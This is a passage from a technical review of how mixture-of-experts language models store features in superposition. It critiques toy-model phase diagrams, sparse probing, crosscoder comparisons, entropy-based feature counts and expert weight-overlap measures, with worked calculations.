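Such a test would also need to correct for column length. If only one of five equally weighted experts stores a feature, that expert's column for the feature needs a squared norm of 5 to return the feature in full. This larger norm can raise the count without any superposition.

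### How a phase diagram works

The number of features per dimension is an average over all features, whereas a phase diagram shows how a model stores one feature under different conditions. Elhage and colleagues made phase diagrams for dense models with two features and one hidden dimension. They kept the importance of the first feature at 1 and varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10 and the feature density from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. The colour of each point shows whether the models did not store the second feature, stored it in superposition or used the whole dimension for it.

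They compared the trained models with three natural solutions whose loss they could calculate. For density $p$, importance $r$ of the second feature, and no biases, the expected losses are:

| Weights | Second feature | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $[1, 0]$ | Dropped | $rp/3$ |
| $[0, 1]$ | Has the dimension to itself | $p/3$ |
| $[1, -1]$ | In superposition | $(1 + r)\,p^2/6$ |

The model makes an error on the opposite pair only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. It then returns 0 for the feature with the smaller value and the difference between the two values for the other feature. Both errors equal the smaller value, whose square averages 1/6.

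At $p = 0.5$, dropping the second feature is best when $r$ is below 1/3, dropping the first is best when $r$ is above 3, and storing both in opposite directions is best in between. As $r$ passes 1/3, the norm of the second feature in the best solution jumps from 0 to 1. The lowest achievable loss is continuous there, but its slope with respect to $r$ falls abruptly from 0.17 to 0.04. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change. The trained models also showed sharp boundaries.

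Chaudhari and colleagues draw one diagram per expert for the last feature in the data, varying feature sparsity from 0.1 to 1 and importance from 0.1 to 3. For each cell, they train ten models and keep the one with the lowest loss. A cell is white if the expert stores the feature with a small norm. Otherwise, its colour ranges from blue-purple for a low interference score to red for a high one. The three solutions in the table would be white, blue-purple and red. At a sparsity of exactly 1, every input is zero, so cells at that edge cannot show how training stores features.

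Their importance factor $r$ moves the boundaries because it multiplies the feature's value instead of weighting its error. Lowering $r$ reduces the loss from dropping the feature, but it also reduces the feature's interference with its partner. For $r$ up to 1, the loss is $r^2p/3$ if the model drops the last feature and $2p^2(r^2/3 - r^3/6)$ if it stores an opposite pair, so the boundary lies at $r = 2 - 1/p$. Above $r = 1$, the two features swap roles.

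| Feature density | Pair is best: $r$ weights the error | Pair is best: $r$ multiplies the value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only a tie at $r = 1$ | Only a tie at $r = 1$ |
| 0.75 | 0.60 to 1.67 | 0.67 to 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 to 3 | Every $r$ |
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 19 | Every $r$ |

With Chaudhari and colleagues' version of importance, even a very weak feature is worth storing once the density falls below one half. A dense model's diagram from this setup should therefore look different from the original diagram, even if both models behave the same way.

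### Phase diagrams for mixtures

Chaudhari and colleagues examine three small architectures, increasing the number of experts from one to the number of features. The router always selects one expert, so the total number of dimensions grows with the number of experts while the number of active dimensions stays the same.

| Features | Width $m$ | Total dimensions, dense | With 2 experts | With 3 experts |
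|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The dense models all showed clear boundaries. In the models with two experts, some experts' diagrams resembled the dense one but had more gradual transitions. The experts whose diagrams did not resemble it had much lower interference scores. In each case, one expert tended to isolate the most important feature.

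The architectures differed in how they represented the last feature. With two features and $m = 1$, the dense model dropped it when features were dense, while the mixture mostly kept it. Mixtures with three features and $m = 1$ showed no such improvement. With three features and $m = 2$, the dense model dropped the last feature when it was unimportant and features were fairly dense. Adding experts increased the feature's norm under those conditions.

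Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that mixtures lack the phase changes of dense models and that thinking of them as collections of dense models is misleading. But extra capacity alone could remove a phase boundary. A dense model with two features and two hidden dimensions can store both features at right angles at every sparsity and importance, so its diagram should be blue throughout. A mixture of two one-dimensional experts also has two dimensions in total. Only one mixture in the table, with three features and two experts of width 1, has fewer total dimensions than features. The paper describes one of that mixture's diagrams as still mostly discrete between sparsities of 0.5 and 0.7.

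A fair test of the phase change would therefore include dense models with the same total number of dimensions. The router would still matter, because a mixture cannot use all its dimensions on one input. In the mixture with two features, each expert can store only one at full strength without interference, so the mixture loses one when both are active, while the dense model with two dimensions keeps both.

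Average loss fell as the number of experts rose, so the mixtures reconstructed better than the dense model here. At equal total parameters, the dense model did better. Neighbouring cells in the diagrams also became less consistent as experts were added, especially when there were as many experts as features. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this to less stable training. The inconsistency makes the diagrams harder to read, because random variation between cells can look like a gradual transition.

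### The mixed region

In three of the diagrams for two-expert mixtures, cells at sparsities between about 0.48 and 0.7 are a mixture of white, blue and red. All three diagrams are for models with three features, one with $m = 1$ and two with $m = 2$. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that isolated and overlapping solutions have similar losses there, so training does not settle consistently on either.

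Calculations for the dense model fit this explanation. With three features in two dimensions, the model can drop the last feature or pair it with another. Without biases, and with importance at most 1, pairing always gives a lower loss once the sparsity exceeds 0.5. If the model uses a bias to return the average value of a dropped feature, dropping adds less loss. The two solutions then have equal loss at a sparsity of 0.43 when $r = 1$ and 0.64 when $r$ is close to 0, a range that overlaps much of the mixed region. These figures leave out biases for the paired features, which would slightly lower the loss from pairing.

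However, the near-tie does not explain why the dense diagrams stay sharp, because the dense model has it too. A mixture-of-experts model has more ways to reach a similar loss, since either expert can store the last feature and the router can divide the inputs differently. Keeping the best of ten models may therefore not be enough to find the same solution in every cell.

Expert labels could also produce a mixed pattern. Tran and colleagues show that reordering the experts together with their rows of the router matrix leaves a mixture's output unchanged, except when router scores tie. Each cell comes from a separately trained model, so "expert 1" in one cell need not correspond to "expert 1" in another. The published description of the diagrams includes no rule for matching experts across cells.

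The diagrams show consistent differences between experts over large areas, which suggests that the expert labels were not completely random. If they were, a region where one expert isolates the last feature and the other stores it in an opposite pair in every cell would appear as a patchwork of blue and red in both diagrams, even though every model had found the same solution. A shared random seed could explain the consistency, because it would give neighbouring cells the same initial weights.

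To match two or three experts between neighbouring cells, one can try every order (two or six in total) and keep the one that makes the Gram matrices most similar. Tran and colleagues developed a more general algorithm that aligns experts in separately trained models by comparing their weights. A simpler option is to plot quantities that do not depend on expert labels, such as the last feature's largest norm in any expert or the number of experts that store it.

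### Measuring the sharpness of a transition

Chaudhari and colleagues call their transitions sharp or continuous based on how the diagrams look, and do not report a measure of sharpness. A grid of cells alone cannot distinguish the two, because a steep but continuous change looks like a jump if the cells are too far apart.

Physicists study such transitions with an order parameter, a quantity that takes different values in different phases. *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026) proposes doing the same for autoencoders by varying a single setting, such as compression strength, and tracking the distribution of overlaps between separately trained copies of a model, including the mean and variance of the overlaps.

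In the toy mixture, a suitable order parameter would be the largest squared norm of the last feature in any expert. Suppose its average over many models in one cell is 0.5. If half the models store the feature fully and half drop it, the variance is 0.25, which points to two competing solutions. If every model stores it with a squared norm of 0.5, the variance is 0, which points to a gradual change. Keeping only the lowest-loss model discards this information. Averaging nine models, as Elhage and colleagues did, gives the cell the same colour in both cases, so the variance must also be reported to distinguish them.

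Another test is to interpolate between the weights of two models from the same cell. Tran and colleagues define the loss barrier as how far the loss along this path rises above a straight line between the losses at its ends. After matching experts, they found paths with consistently low loss between independently trained mixture-of-experts models across a range of architectures and datasets. In the toy model, the experts' hidden spaces would also need to be aligned, because rotating them does not change the output. A barrier that remained after matching and alignment would be evidence that the models had found different solutions.

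### Can routing replace superposition?

Mixture-of-experts models might be expected to have less superposition because giving each feature its own neuron takes little extra compute when inactive neurons are skipped. Suppose two features are each active independently on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and a network uses compute for a neuron only when it is active. A neuron shared by both features is active on $2p - p^2$ of inputs, while two dedicated neurons are active on $2p$ in total. At $p = 0.1$, these values are 0.19 and 0.20, so the dedicated neurons use only about 5% more compute, and they remove the interference on the 1% of inputs that contain both features.

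At $p = 0.01$ the overhead falls to 0.5%, but the benefit also shrinks, because both features are active together on only one input in 10,000. These results are consistent with preliminary comparisons by Elhage and colleagues, who measured how much loss a solution removes per activation. On that measure, superposition did not appear optimal, but it became as good as dedicated dimensions in the limit of very sparse features. Herbst and colleagues interpret their tests of single neurons in language models as evidence that sparse routing reduces superposition.

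A real mixture has to turn neurons on in blocks, so it can make these savings only if the features in a block tend to be useful on the same inputs. The idealised construction by Chaudhari and colleagues avoids this restriction by giving each possible set of $a$ active features its own expert. For 100 features with at most five active, it needs

$$\binom{100}{5} = \frac{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97 \times 96}{5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 75{,}287{,}520$$

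experts. Each feature has a copy in 3,764,376 of them. With five hidden dimensions per expert, the experts contain 37.6 billion weights, while a dense model with 100 hidden dimensions could store every feature at right angles with 10,000.

Fewer experts are needed when each one is wider. An expert with ten dimensions can store ten features at right angles, which covers 252 sets of five, so at least 298,760 experts are needed. With 20 dimensions, the minimum is about 4,900. The paper gives the number of experts as $\binom{n}{m}$, which matches the construction only when $m = a$. For $m = 20$, that formula gives about $5 \times 10^{20}$, wrongly implying that wider experts make the problem much harder.

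The limit on active features also has to hold for every input. In the toy data each feature is active independently, so at a density of 0.05 an input has five active features on average but more than five 38% of the time. The limit holds for every input only when features are so sparse that at most a few are ever active together.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies the extreme case, in which every input has one active feature. The construction then needs 100 experts of width 1 for 100 features. But a dense model with 50 dimensions can also reconstruct every input perfectly by storing the features in opposite pairs, because no two features are active together. Reconstruction error alone therefore gives no reason to prefer routing.

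Selecting several experts at once reduces the number of experts needed far more than widening them does. Suppose each of 100 experts has one hidden dimension and stores one feature with a squared norm of 5. The router selects five experts and scores each at a tiny multiple of its feature's value, so the gating weights are all close to 0.2. If at most five features are active, the router selects their experts, and each returns its feature at full strength. If fewer than five are active, the router also selects experts whose features are 0, and these return 0.

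This mixture needs 100 experts instead of 75 million because it can select 75 million sets of five. Su and colleagues similarly argue that the number of possible expert selections dominates what a mixture can express. In the toy model, though, the saving in computation is limited because the router needs 10,000 weights to score 100 experts from 100 features, as many as the dense model with 100 dimensions has.

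Routing needs fewer experts when features occur in groups, because one expert can serve a whole group. The toy data of Chaudhari and colleagues has no such groups because its features are independent. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) tests grouped features in a different reconstruction task, with 128 binary features in eight clusters of 16. Each input has one active cluster, whose features turn on with a probability between 0.2 and 1. Every other feature turns on with probability 0.01.

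Unlike the comparison at 100 features, this experiment gives both models the same active width. The dense model has 32 hidden neurons per block, and the mixture runs two of its eight 16-neuron experts. When features in the active cluster turned on with a probability of 0.2, the mixture reconstructed 93.7% of inputs exactly and the dense model 90.0%. At a probability of 1, the dense model did best. All 16 features in the active cluster then turn on together, so the cluster is easy to encode as a single feature. The remaining difficulty is encoding the few features from other clusters, and routing by cluster does not help with that.

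The experiment measured reconstruction, not how many features each expert stored, so the mixture's better result at 0.2 does not show that its experts had less superposition. The mixture also has 128 hidden neurons per block in total, four times as many as the dense model. Comparing both with a dense model that has 128 neurons per block would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra neurons and how much the mixture loses by running only a quarter of them.

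## Measuring superposition in trained language models

In the toy study by Chaudhari and colleagues, mixtures of experts stored fewer features per dimension than a dense model of the same total width. Testing this in trained language models requires different measures, because the toy scores are all computed from a matrix with one column per feature, and nobody has such a matrix for a trained language model.

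### Why the toy scores do not carry over

A typical expert in a language model has three weight matrices. In the notation of Herbst and colleagues, it turns an input $x$ into hidden activations $h$ and then into an output $y$:

$$h = \mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad y = W_{\text{down}}\,h .$$

Swish is a smooth function similar to the ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The entries of $h$ are the expert's neurons. Each column of $W_{\text{down}}$ corresponds to a neuron, so a chart of the column norms would describe neurons instead of features.

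The chart would not even describe neurons reliably, because a trained expert, unlike the toy model, has separate matrices that can be rescaled against each other. Multiplying row $j$ of $W_{\text{up}}$ by 10 and dividing column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ by 10 reduces the column's squared norm by a factor of 100 without changing the expert's output. Measuring the product of the row's and column's lengths would fix this problem, because the product stays the same, but the missing list of features is harder to replace.

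Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, give both reasons for abandoning weight norms outside toy models. As a workaround, they also tried estimating the features with a sparse autoencoder and applying the Frobenius count to its weights. In toy models where the correct values ran from about 1 to 4, this gave values between 0.1 and 0.7. The penalty that keeps the autoencoder's features rarely active also changes the lengths of its weight vectors.

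Rotating the toy model's hidden space leaves its output unchanged, but rotating $h$ in a trained expert generally changes the output, because Swish and the entry-by-entry product act on each neuron separately. A trained expert's neuron axes are therefore not arbitrary, so it makes sense to ask how many neurons the model needs to represent a concept.

### How k-sparse probing works

Herbst and colleagues answer that question with k-sparse probing, a technique they take from earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect a concept from a model's activations. The $k$ in the name is the number of neurons the probe may read, and has nothing to do with the number of experts that the router selects. The procedure has five steps:

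1. Choose a yes-or-no concept, such as "this token is in a LaTeX superscript", and collect tokens (words or pieces of words) with and without it.
2. Run the model and record the activation $h_j$ of every neuron at each token.
3. For each neuron, compute the difference between its average activation with the concept and without it:
$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{concept present}] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{concept absent}]\,\big| .$$
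4. Keep the $k$ neurons with the largest differences and train a logistic regression on them, using 75% of the tokens.
5. Score the classifier on the remaining 25%.

The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the concept) and recall (the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags). If 100 tokens have the concept and the probe flags 90 tokens, 80 of them correctly, precision is 0.89, recall is 0.80, and F1 is 0.84.

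A high score at $k = 1$ means that a single neuron is almost enough to detect the concept. If the score is low at $k = 1$ and rises steadily to $k = 64$, the information is spread over many neurons.

The third step depends on the scale of the neurons. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 multiplies its $a_j$ by 10 but doesn't help it separate the two groups of tokens. The published formula does not standardise the neurons first, so a one-neuron probe may use a neuron with large, noisy activations when a better one exists. A low score at $k = 1$ therefore doesn't prove that no single neuron represents the concept. This problem affects a mixture less when researchers try one neuron in every expert and keep the best.

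### Experts compared with dense layers

Herbst and colleagues probed six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX concepts, 20 code concepts and 10 surface properties of text, such as containing a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They trained probes with $k$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 on every layer, and on every expert in the mixtures. For each concept and each $k$, they reported the score of the best layer in a dense model, or the best expert in the whole model for a mixture.

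The mixtures scored higher than dense models with roughly the same number of active parameters, and the gap was largest at $k = 1$. Scores for the mixtures also varied less between concepts. Herbst and colleagues describe many of the one-neuron scores as nearly perfect, but they publish the averages only as curves. In the ICML version of the paper, the axes for the four main comparisons are labelled from 0.80 to 1.00, so the average gaps are probably no larger than about 0.2.

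Comparing OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B controls for total size, since both have about 7 billion parameters. OLMoE-1B-7B uses only about 1 billion of them on each token, while OLMo-7B uses them all. OLMoE-1B-7B still scored higher, so neither total nor active parameter count alone explains the result. However, OLMoE-1B-7B has about 1.05 million neurons (16 layers of 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each), about three times as many as OLMo-7B, which has about 350,000 (32 layers of 11,008).

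Among the mixture-of-experts models, those that activate a smaller fraction of their experts scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6% of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which activates a quarter. The labels on this plot range only from 0.90 to 1.00, so the whole effect is probably about 0.1 or less.

Mixtral is the only model with an active fraction of 0.25, and it differs from Qwen3-30B-A3B in many other ways. Different companies trained them, and a Mixtral expert has 14,336 neurons while a Qwen3 expert has 768. Mixtral is also the only one of the twelve models that Herbst and colleagues ran with weights rounded to 8 bits. The comparisons with dense models have similar problems, because only the OLMo and Qwen3 pairs each come from a single family. Mixtral's dense partner, Pythia-12b, has a different activation function and different training data. Isolating the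 effect of the active fraction would require training models that differ only in that fraction.

The April 2026 preprint called the lower polysemanticity "a direct result of architectural sparsity". The ICML version concludes instead that sparsity explains the results better than total parameter count alone does, which is closer to what the comparisons support.

### Choosing the best of many probes

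The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and mixtures have many more scores than dense models. At $k = 1$, the procedure tests one neuron per layer in a dense model and one neuron per expert in a mixture, which gives 32 candidates in OLMo-7B, 1,024 in OLMoE-1B-7B and 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Scores for candidates in a mixture are also noisier, because Herbst and colleagues test an expert only on the tokens that the router sends to it. If the router uses all experts equally, each expert in OLMoE-1B-7B receives 625 of the 5,000 tokens. A quarter of those, about 156, are used for testing, compared with 1,250 for a layer in a dense model.

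The size of this effect can be estimated by supposing that every candidate in every model truly classifies 85% of tokens correctly. If the test errors are independent, the expected score of the best candidate is:

| Model | Active fraction | Candidates at $k = 1$ | Test tokens per candidate | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 1,250 | 0.87 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 312 | 0.90 |
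| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 156 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | 78 | 0.98 |

The table has the same order as the published results, although all the candidates are equally good. The real inflation is probably smaller, because experts differ in quality and some of their errors are correlated. But the calculation shows that selection alone could produce differences as large as those in the plots.

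Choosing the best expert on a separate set of tokens would remove this bias, but Herbst and colleagues do not mention doing so. They also report no control with artificial experts, such as random groups of neurons from each dense layer, with every group tested on a small random sample of tokens. If the best random group scored nearly as well as the best real expert, the advantage would come from the number of attempts.

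### Probing only the routed tokens

Restricting the test to routed tokens also changes the mix of tokens with and without the concept. The original sample is balanced, but an expert that mainly handles mathematics may receive mostly tokens from LaTeX formulas. If a share $\pi$ of an expert's tokens have the concept, a probe that ignores the neurons and always answers yes has a precision of $\pi$ and a recall of 1, so

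$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

Always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced sample, 0.89 when 80% of the tokens have the concept and 0.95 when 90% do. Choosing the expert with the highest F1 therefore favours experts whose samples contain mostly tokens with the concept. Herbst and colleagues do not report rebalancing the classes after the filter, or the class shares for the experts they selected. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tokens with and without the concept, would avoid this problem because always answering yes scores 0.5 regardless of the class shares.

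The best expert may also receive only a small share of the tokens with the concept. Suppose an expert receives 12.5% of these tokens and one of its neurons detects the concept perfectly. The neuron's F1 on routed tokens is 1. On all tokens, it misses 87.5% of the cases, so its recall is 0.125 and its F1 is 0.22. A neuron in a dense layer has to detect the concept across all tokens to score well.

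In an appendix to the study, Herbst and colleagues counted the experts whose score was within 95% of the best expert's for each concept and layer. The plotted counts reach dozens in some layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, so a high score for the best expert does not mean that this expert alone represents the concept. Unbalanced samples could raise these counts too.

Part of the advantage from filtering is a real effect of routing. For example, a neuron might respond to both numerals and French words. In a dense model, a one-neuron probe for numerals would make errors on French text. If the router never sends French text to the neuron's expert, the probe makes no such errors, and French words cause no interference at that neuron. The filter is therefore appropriate for measuring interference in use. It can't show whether training produced different weights, because the neuron would still respond to French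 words if its expert received them.

### What a one-neuron score means

A one-neuron probe tests whether a neuron separates one concept from a sample of other tokens, but not whether the neuron responds to anything else. If a neuron responds to both superscripts and river names, a probe for superscripts will make few errors as long as river names are rare in the sample. A more direct test of polysemanticity would count how many unrelated concepts a neuron detects.

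Low scores are ambiguous too. A broad concept such as "verb" may be a collection of narrower features, each with its own neuron. Reading only one of those neurons would miss most verbs, even though each neuron had a single meaning. The concept would be easier to detect in an expert that received only one kind of verb. A model can also spread a feature over several neurons without superposition, as in the earlier example of two rotated features.

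Herbst and colleagues treat low scores in dense models as evidence of superposition, but polysemanticity can rise while superposition falls. Earlier work found that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, makes networks spread features over several neurons. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the number of features in small networks by up to half. They suggest that the extra copies of features leave room for fewer distinct ones.

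Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a six-level scale, from its presence in the hidden state to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

### From neurons to whole experts

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts are also coherent as whole units. For each expert, they gave a language model 20 passages on which the expert had a strong effect and asked it to describe the expert's role in one sentence. A second language model used the description to distinguish 10 more passages for that expert from 10 passages for other experts in the same layer. Most F1 scores were above 0.8, and the model with the smallest active fraction again had the highest average.

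This test covers only a small part of what an expert does. The passages come from the 40 with the largest expert output in a sample of 2 million tokens, and they may share a theme that the expert's other inputs do not. *RouterInterp* also asks a language model to predict, from a written explanation, when the router selects an expert. Its average score for OLMoE-1B-7B is 0.60, and its explanations combine several features for each expert. Because the two scores use different examples, they do not show which method is better. However, looking only at an expert's strongest outputs may make it seem simpler than it is.

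A second experiment used prompts written to match the descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE-1B-7B. The router selected the matching expert on most of these prompts, well above the 12.5% expected when eight of 64 experts run. On prompts written for other experts, the expert did not run in 80% of cases. An evenly used expert would be idle on 87.5% of tokens, though Herbst and colleagues present the 80% figure as further support.

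### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers choose in advance. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns features from two models at once and reconstructs the hidden states of both. Each learned feature $i$ has one activation $f_i(x)$ for both models, but a separate direction, called a decoder vector, in each:

$$\hat h^{\text{dense}} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\text{dense}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{MoE}} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\text{MoE}} .$$

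If only one model uses a feature, training should shrink the other model's decoder vector towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_i = \frac12\left(\frac{\|d_i^{\text{dense}}\| - \|d_i^{\text{MoE}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_i^{\text{dense}}\|,\,\|d_i^{\text{MoE}}\|\right)} + 1\right).$$

A value of 0 means only the mixture uses the feature, 1 means only the dense model does, and 0.5 means the two decoder vectors have equal length.

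Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, applied this method to a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters. Both models were trained on about a billion tokens of scientific text, code and simple stories. The crosscoder reconstructed the third layer's outputs and explained about 87% of their variance.

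| Class | $\Delta$ | Learned features | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the mixture | 0 to 0.3 | 910 | 4% |
| Shared by both models | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | 82% |
| Specific to the dense model | 0.7 to 1 | 3,226 | 14% |

A "shared" feature here is one that both models have. The third layer's output combines the contributions of all selected experts, so the crosscoder cannot show whether a feature came from one expert or several.

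The cut-offs can class a feature as specific to one model even when the other model also uses it. For example, a decoder norm of 1 in the dense model and 0.5 in the mixture gives $\Delta = 0.75$, which counts as specific to the dense model. At the boundary of 0.7, the norm in the mixture is 60% of the norm in the dense model. The distribution of $\Delta$ had no clear gaps between the three classes, so other cut-offs could change the counts considerably.

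The overall scale of the activations also matters. If the mixture's outputs were half as large, its decoder vectors would tend to be half as long, and features that both models use equally would move from 0.5 to 0.75. The method description doesn't mention rescaling the two models' activations to the same size, so some of the 3,226 features specific to the dense model may result from a difference in scale.

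In the crosscoder study, Chaudhari and colleagues found that a standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their two decoder vectors were nearly at right angles. They take this as a sign that the method overestimates sharing. But the models were trained separately, so nothing forces them to use the same direction for the same feature. Two random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles, so one would expect the decoder vectors to be too, even for a feature that both models represent.

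They responded by forcing a chosen group of features to have the same decoder vector in both models, so those features have a cosine similarity of about 1. Many of the other features classed as shared remained poorly aligned, and some had exactly opposite decoder vectors. The paper doesn't state how many of the 18,940 belong to the forced group.

The forced group might explain the opposite vectors. Suppose both models represent the same feature, with the direction $(1, 0)$ in the dense model and $(0, 1)$ in the mixture. The crosscoder can use a forced feature with the vector $(0.5, 0.5)$ in both models, plus a second feature with $(0.5, -0.5)$ in the dense model and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ in the mixture. Adding the two gives the correct direction in each model. The method would then count one feature as two shared features, one with the same vector in both models and one with opposite vectors.

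Adding the shared class to each specific class gives 19,850 features for the mixture and 22,166 for the dense model, so the mixture has about 10% fewer. The difference is in the same direction as the toy result, but it is not strong evidence given the uncertainty about scale and cut-offs. The study also reports that features specific to the mixture were active more often than shared ones, while features specific to the dense model were active less often. It concludes that the mixture has more specialised features, although frequent activation usually suggests a broader feature. The study leaves inspecting what the features mean to future work.

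### An entropy-based count of features

Bereska and colleagues estimate the number of features in a single layer from how a sparse autoencoder uses its learned features. They first add up each feature's activations over a large sample of inputs. Dividing by the total for all features gives a share $p_i$, and the shares determine the entropy $H$ and the number of effective features:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = e^{H} .$$

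Dividing $n_{\text{eff}}$ by the number of neurons in the layer gives effective features per neuron. If $q$ features have equal shares, $n_{\text{eff}} = q$. Unequal shares give a smaller number. For a layer with two neurons and four learned features:

| Shares of total activation | Effective features | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
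| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The measure doesn't need a threshold. It uses activations instead of weights, so features that never activate add nothing to it. It is closely related to the participation ratio, which is 2.9 for the second row.

Bereska and colleagues interpret $n_{\text{eff}}$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and they count any value above 1 per neuron as superposition. The last row shows that superposition can also occur when the value is below 1, because four features cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions. A value above 1 does not always mean that the layer loses information. Two equally common features that point in opposite directions and are never active together count as 2 per neuron, but a ReLU decoder recovers both exactly.

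The result also depends on how well the autoencoder finds the features, because it may split one feature into several narrower ones. If a layer stores two features at right angles in two neurons and the autoencoder splits each into three equally used parts, the measure gives 3 effective features per neuron, although the layer has no superposition. When Bereska and colleagues enlarged the autoencoder in a test with small networks, the count levelled off if the penalty on activations was strong enough but kept rising if it was weak. They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical autoencoder settings.

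Their main validation used 100 dense toy models with 20 features and five neurons. The values from the autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the toy models' weights. Correlation ignores constant factors, so this result supports the ranking of models more than the absolute counts.

Their results for a trained language model illustrate the uncertainty about absolute counts. For one layer of Pythia-70M, a small dense model, the paper's text gives 5,600 effective features out of 21,000 that were active at least once. A figure caption for the same layer gives 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, whereas 5,600 would be about 11 times.

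Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, which is another reason for caution. Repeating the entropy count with such an autoencoder would show how much of the result depends on learning the directions.

The measure has apparently not been applied to experts. Bereska and colleagues describe experiments on toy models, small networks for arithmetic and image recognition, and Pythia-70M, none of which use expert routing. Anyone comparing a mixture with a dense model would first have to decide which neurons to count. A layer of OLMoE-1B-7B has 65,536 neurons and uses 8,192 of them on each token. If an autoencoder found 20,000 effective features in the layer's experts, there would be 0.3 features per neuron counting all the neurons, but 2.4 counting only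 the active ones.

Measuring one expert at a time avoids that choice, but the router still affects the result. An expert that receives only a narrow selection of tokens will use fewer features than a dense layer that receives all of them, even if both have the same weights. A dense control of the same width, measured on the same tokens, would separate the effect of token selection from that of training. The counts would also need equally large samples, because rare features may not appear in a small one. For Pythia-70M, the count levelled off only after about 20,000 samples.

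## Measuring overlap between experts in trained language models

Researchers have no table showing which features each expert in a trained language model stores, so they compare the experts' weights, their outputs or the tokens that the router sends them. Each comparison measures how similar two experts are, but similar experts do not necessarily store the same features.

Interpreting such a number requires knowing its chance level, the value that unrelated experts would give. For two random vectors with $D$ entries, the expected squared cosine is $1/D$. We can show this by rescaling both vectors to length 1 and rotating the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis. The squared cosine is then the square of the other vector's first entry. That vector's $D$ squared entries add up to 1 and have equal expected values, so each is $1/D$ on average.

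### Flattened weights

The simplest comparison writes all the entries of expert $i$'s weight matrix as one long vector and rescales it to length 1, which gives $\tilde w_i$. The mean squared overlap is the average squared cosine over all pairs of $N$ experts:

$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(\tilde w_i\cdot\tilde w_j\right)^2 .$$

It is 0 if all the vectors are at right angles and 1 if all the matrices are multiples of one another.

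Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, tested whether pushing experts' weights apart makes their outputs more different. The model had about 130 million parameters and six layers of eight experts, and its router selected two experts per token. Kim trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and added a penalty to the loss equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared overlaps between experts' up-projections. An up-projection is the matrix that maps the 512-dimensional hidden state to an expert's 2,048 neurons. Kim tried seven values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.2. To measure how similar the outputs were, Kim averaged the squared cosine between the two selected experts' outputs over tokens.

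| $\lambda$ | Weight overlap | Output overlap | Output overlap divided by weight overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000543 | 0.572 | 1,053 |
| 0.001 | 0.000752 | 0.581 | 773 |
| 0.01 | 0.00116 | 0.577 | 496 |
| 0.1 | 0.00204 | 0.593 | 290 |
| 0.2 | 0.00278 | 0.564 | 203 |

The penalty increased the overlap it was supposed to reduce. This is surprising, because if training found the exact minimum of the combined loss, a larger $\lambda$ could never give a larger overlap. Kim suggests that the penalty interferes with training, but an error in the code could also explain the result.

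The penalty did not reliably improve predictions either. At $\lambda = 0.001$, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 5.94 to 6.00 on TinyStories, with $p = 0.727$ over five random seeds. It fell from 3.76 to 3.73 on WikiText-103 and from 6.17 to 5.74 on Penn Treebank, though the standard deviation between seeds there was about 1.

### The gap between weights and outputs

Without the penalty, output overlap was about 1,000 times weight overlap, and Kim concludes that the geometry of the weights is largely independent of that of the outputs. But the overlap expected by chance is very different for the two measures, because a flattened up-projection has $2048 \times 512 = 1{,}048{,}576$ entries, while an output has 512.

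| | Entries | Chance level | Measured overlap | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1,048,576 | 0.00000095 | 0.000543 | about 570 |
| Outputs | 512 | 0.00195 | 0.572 | about 293 |

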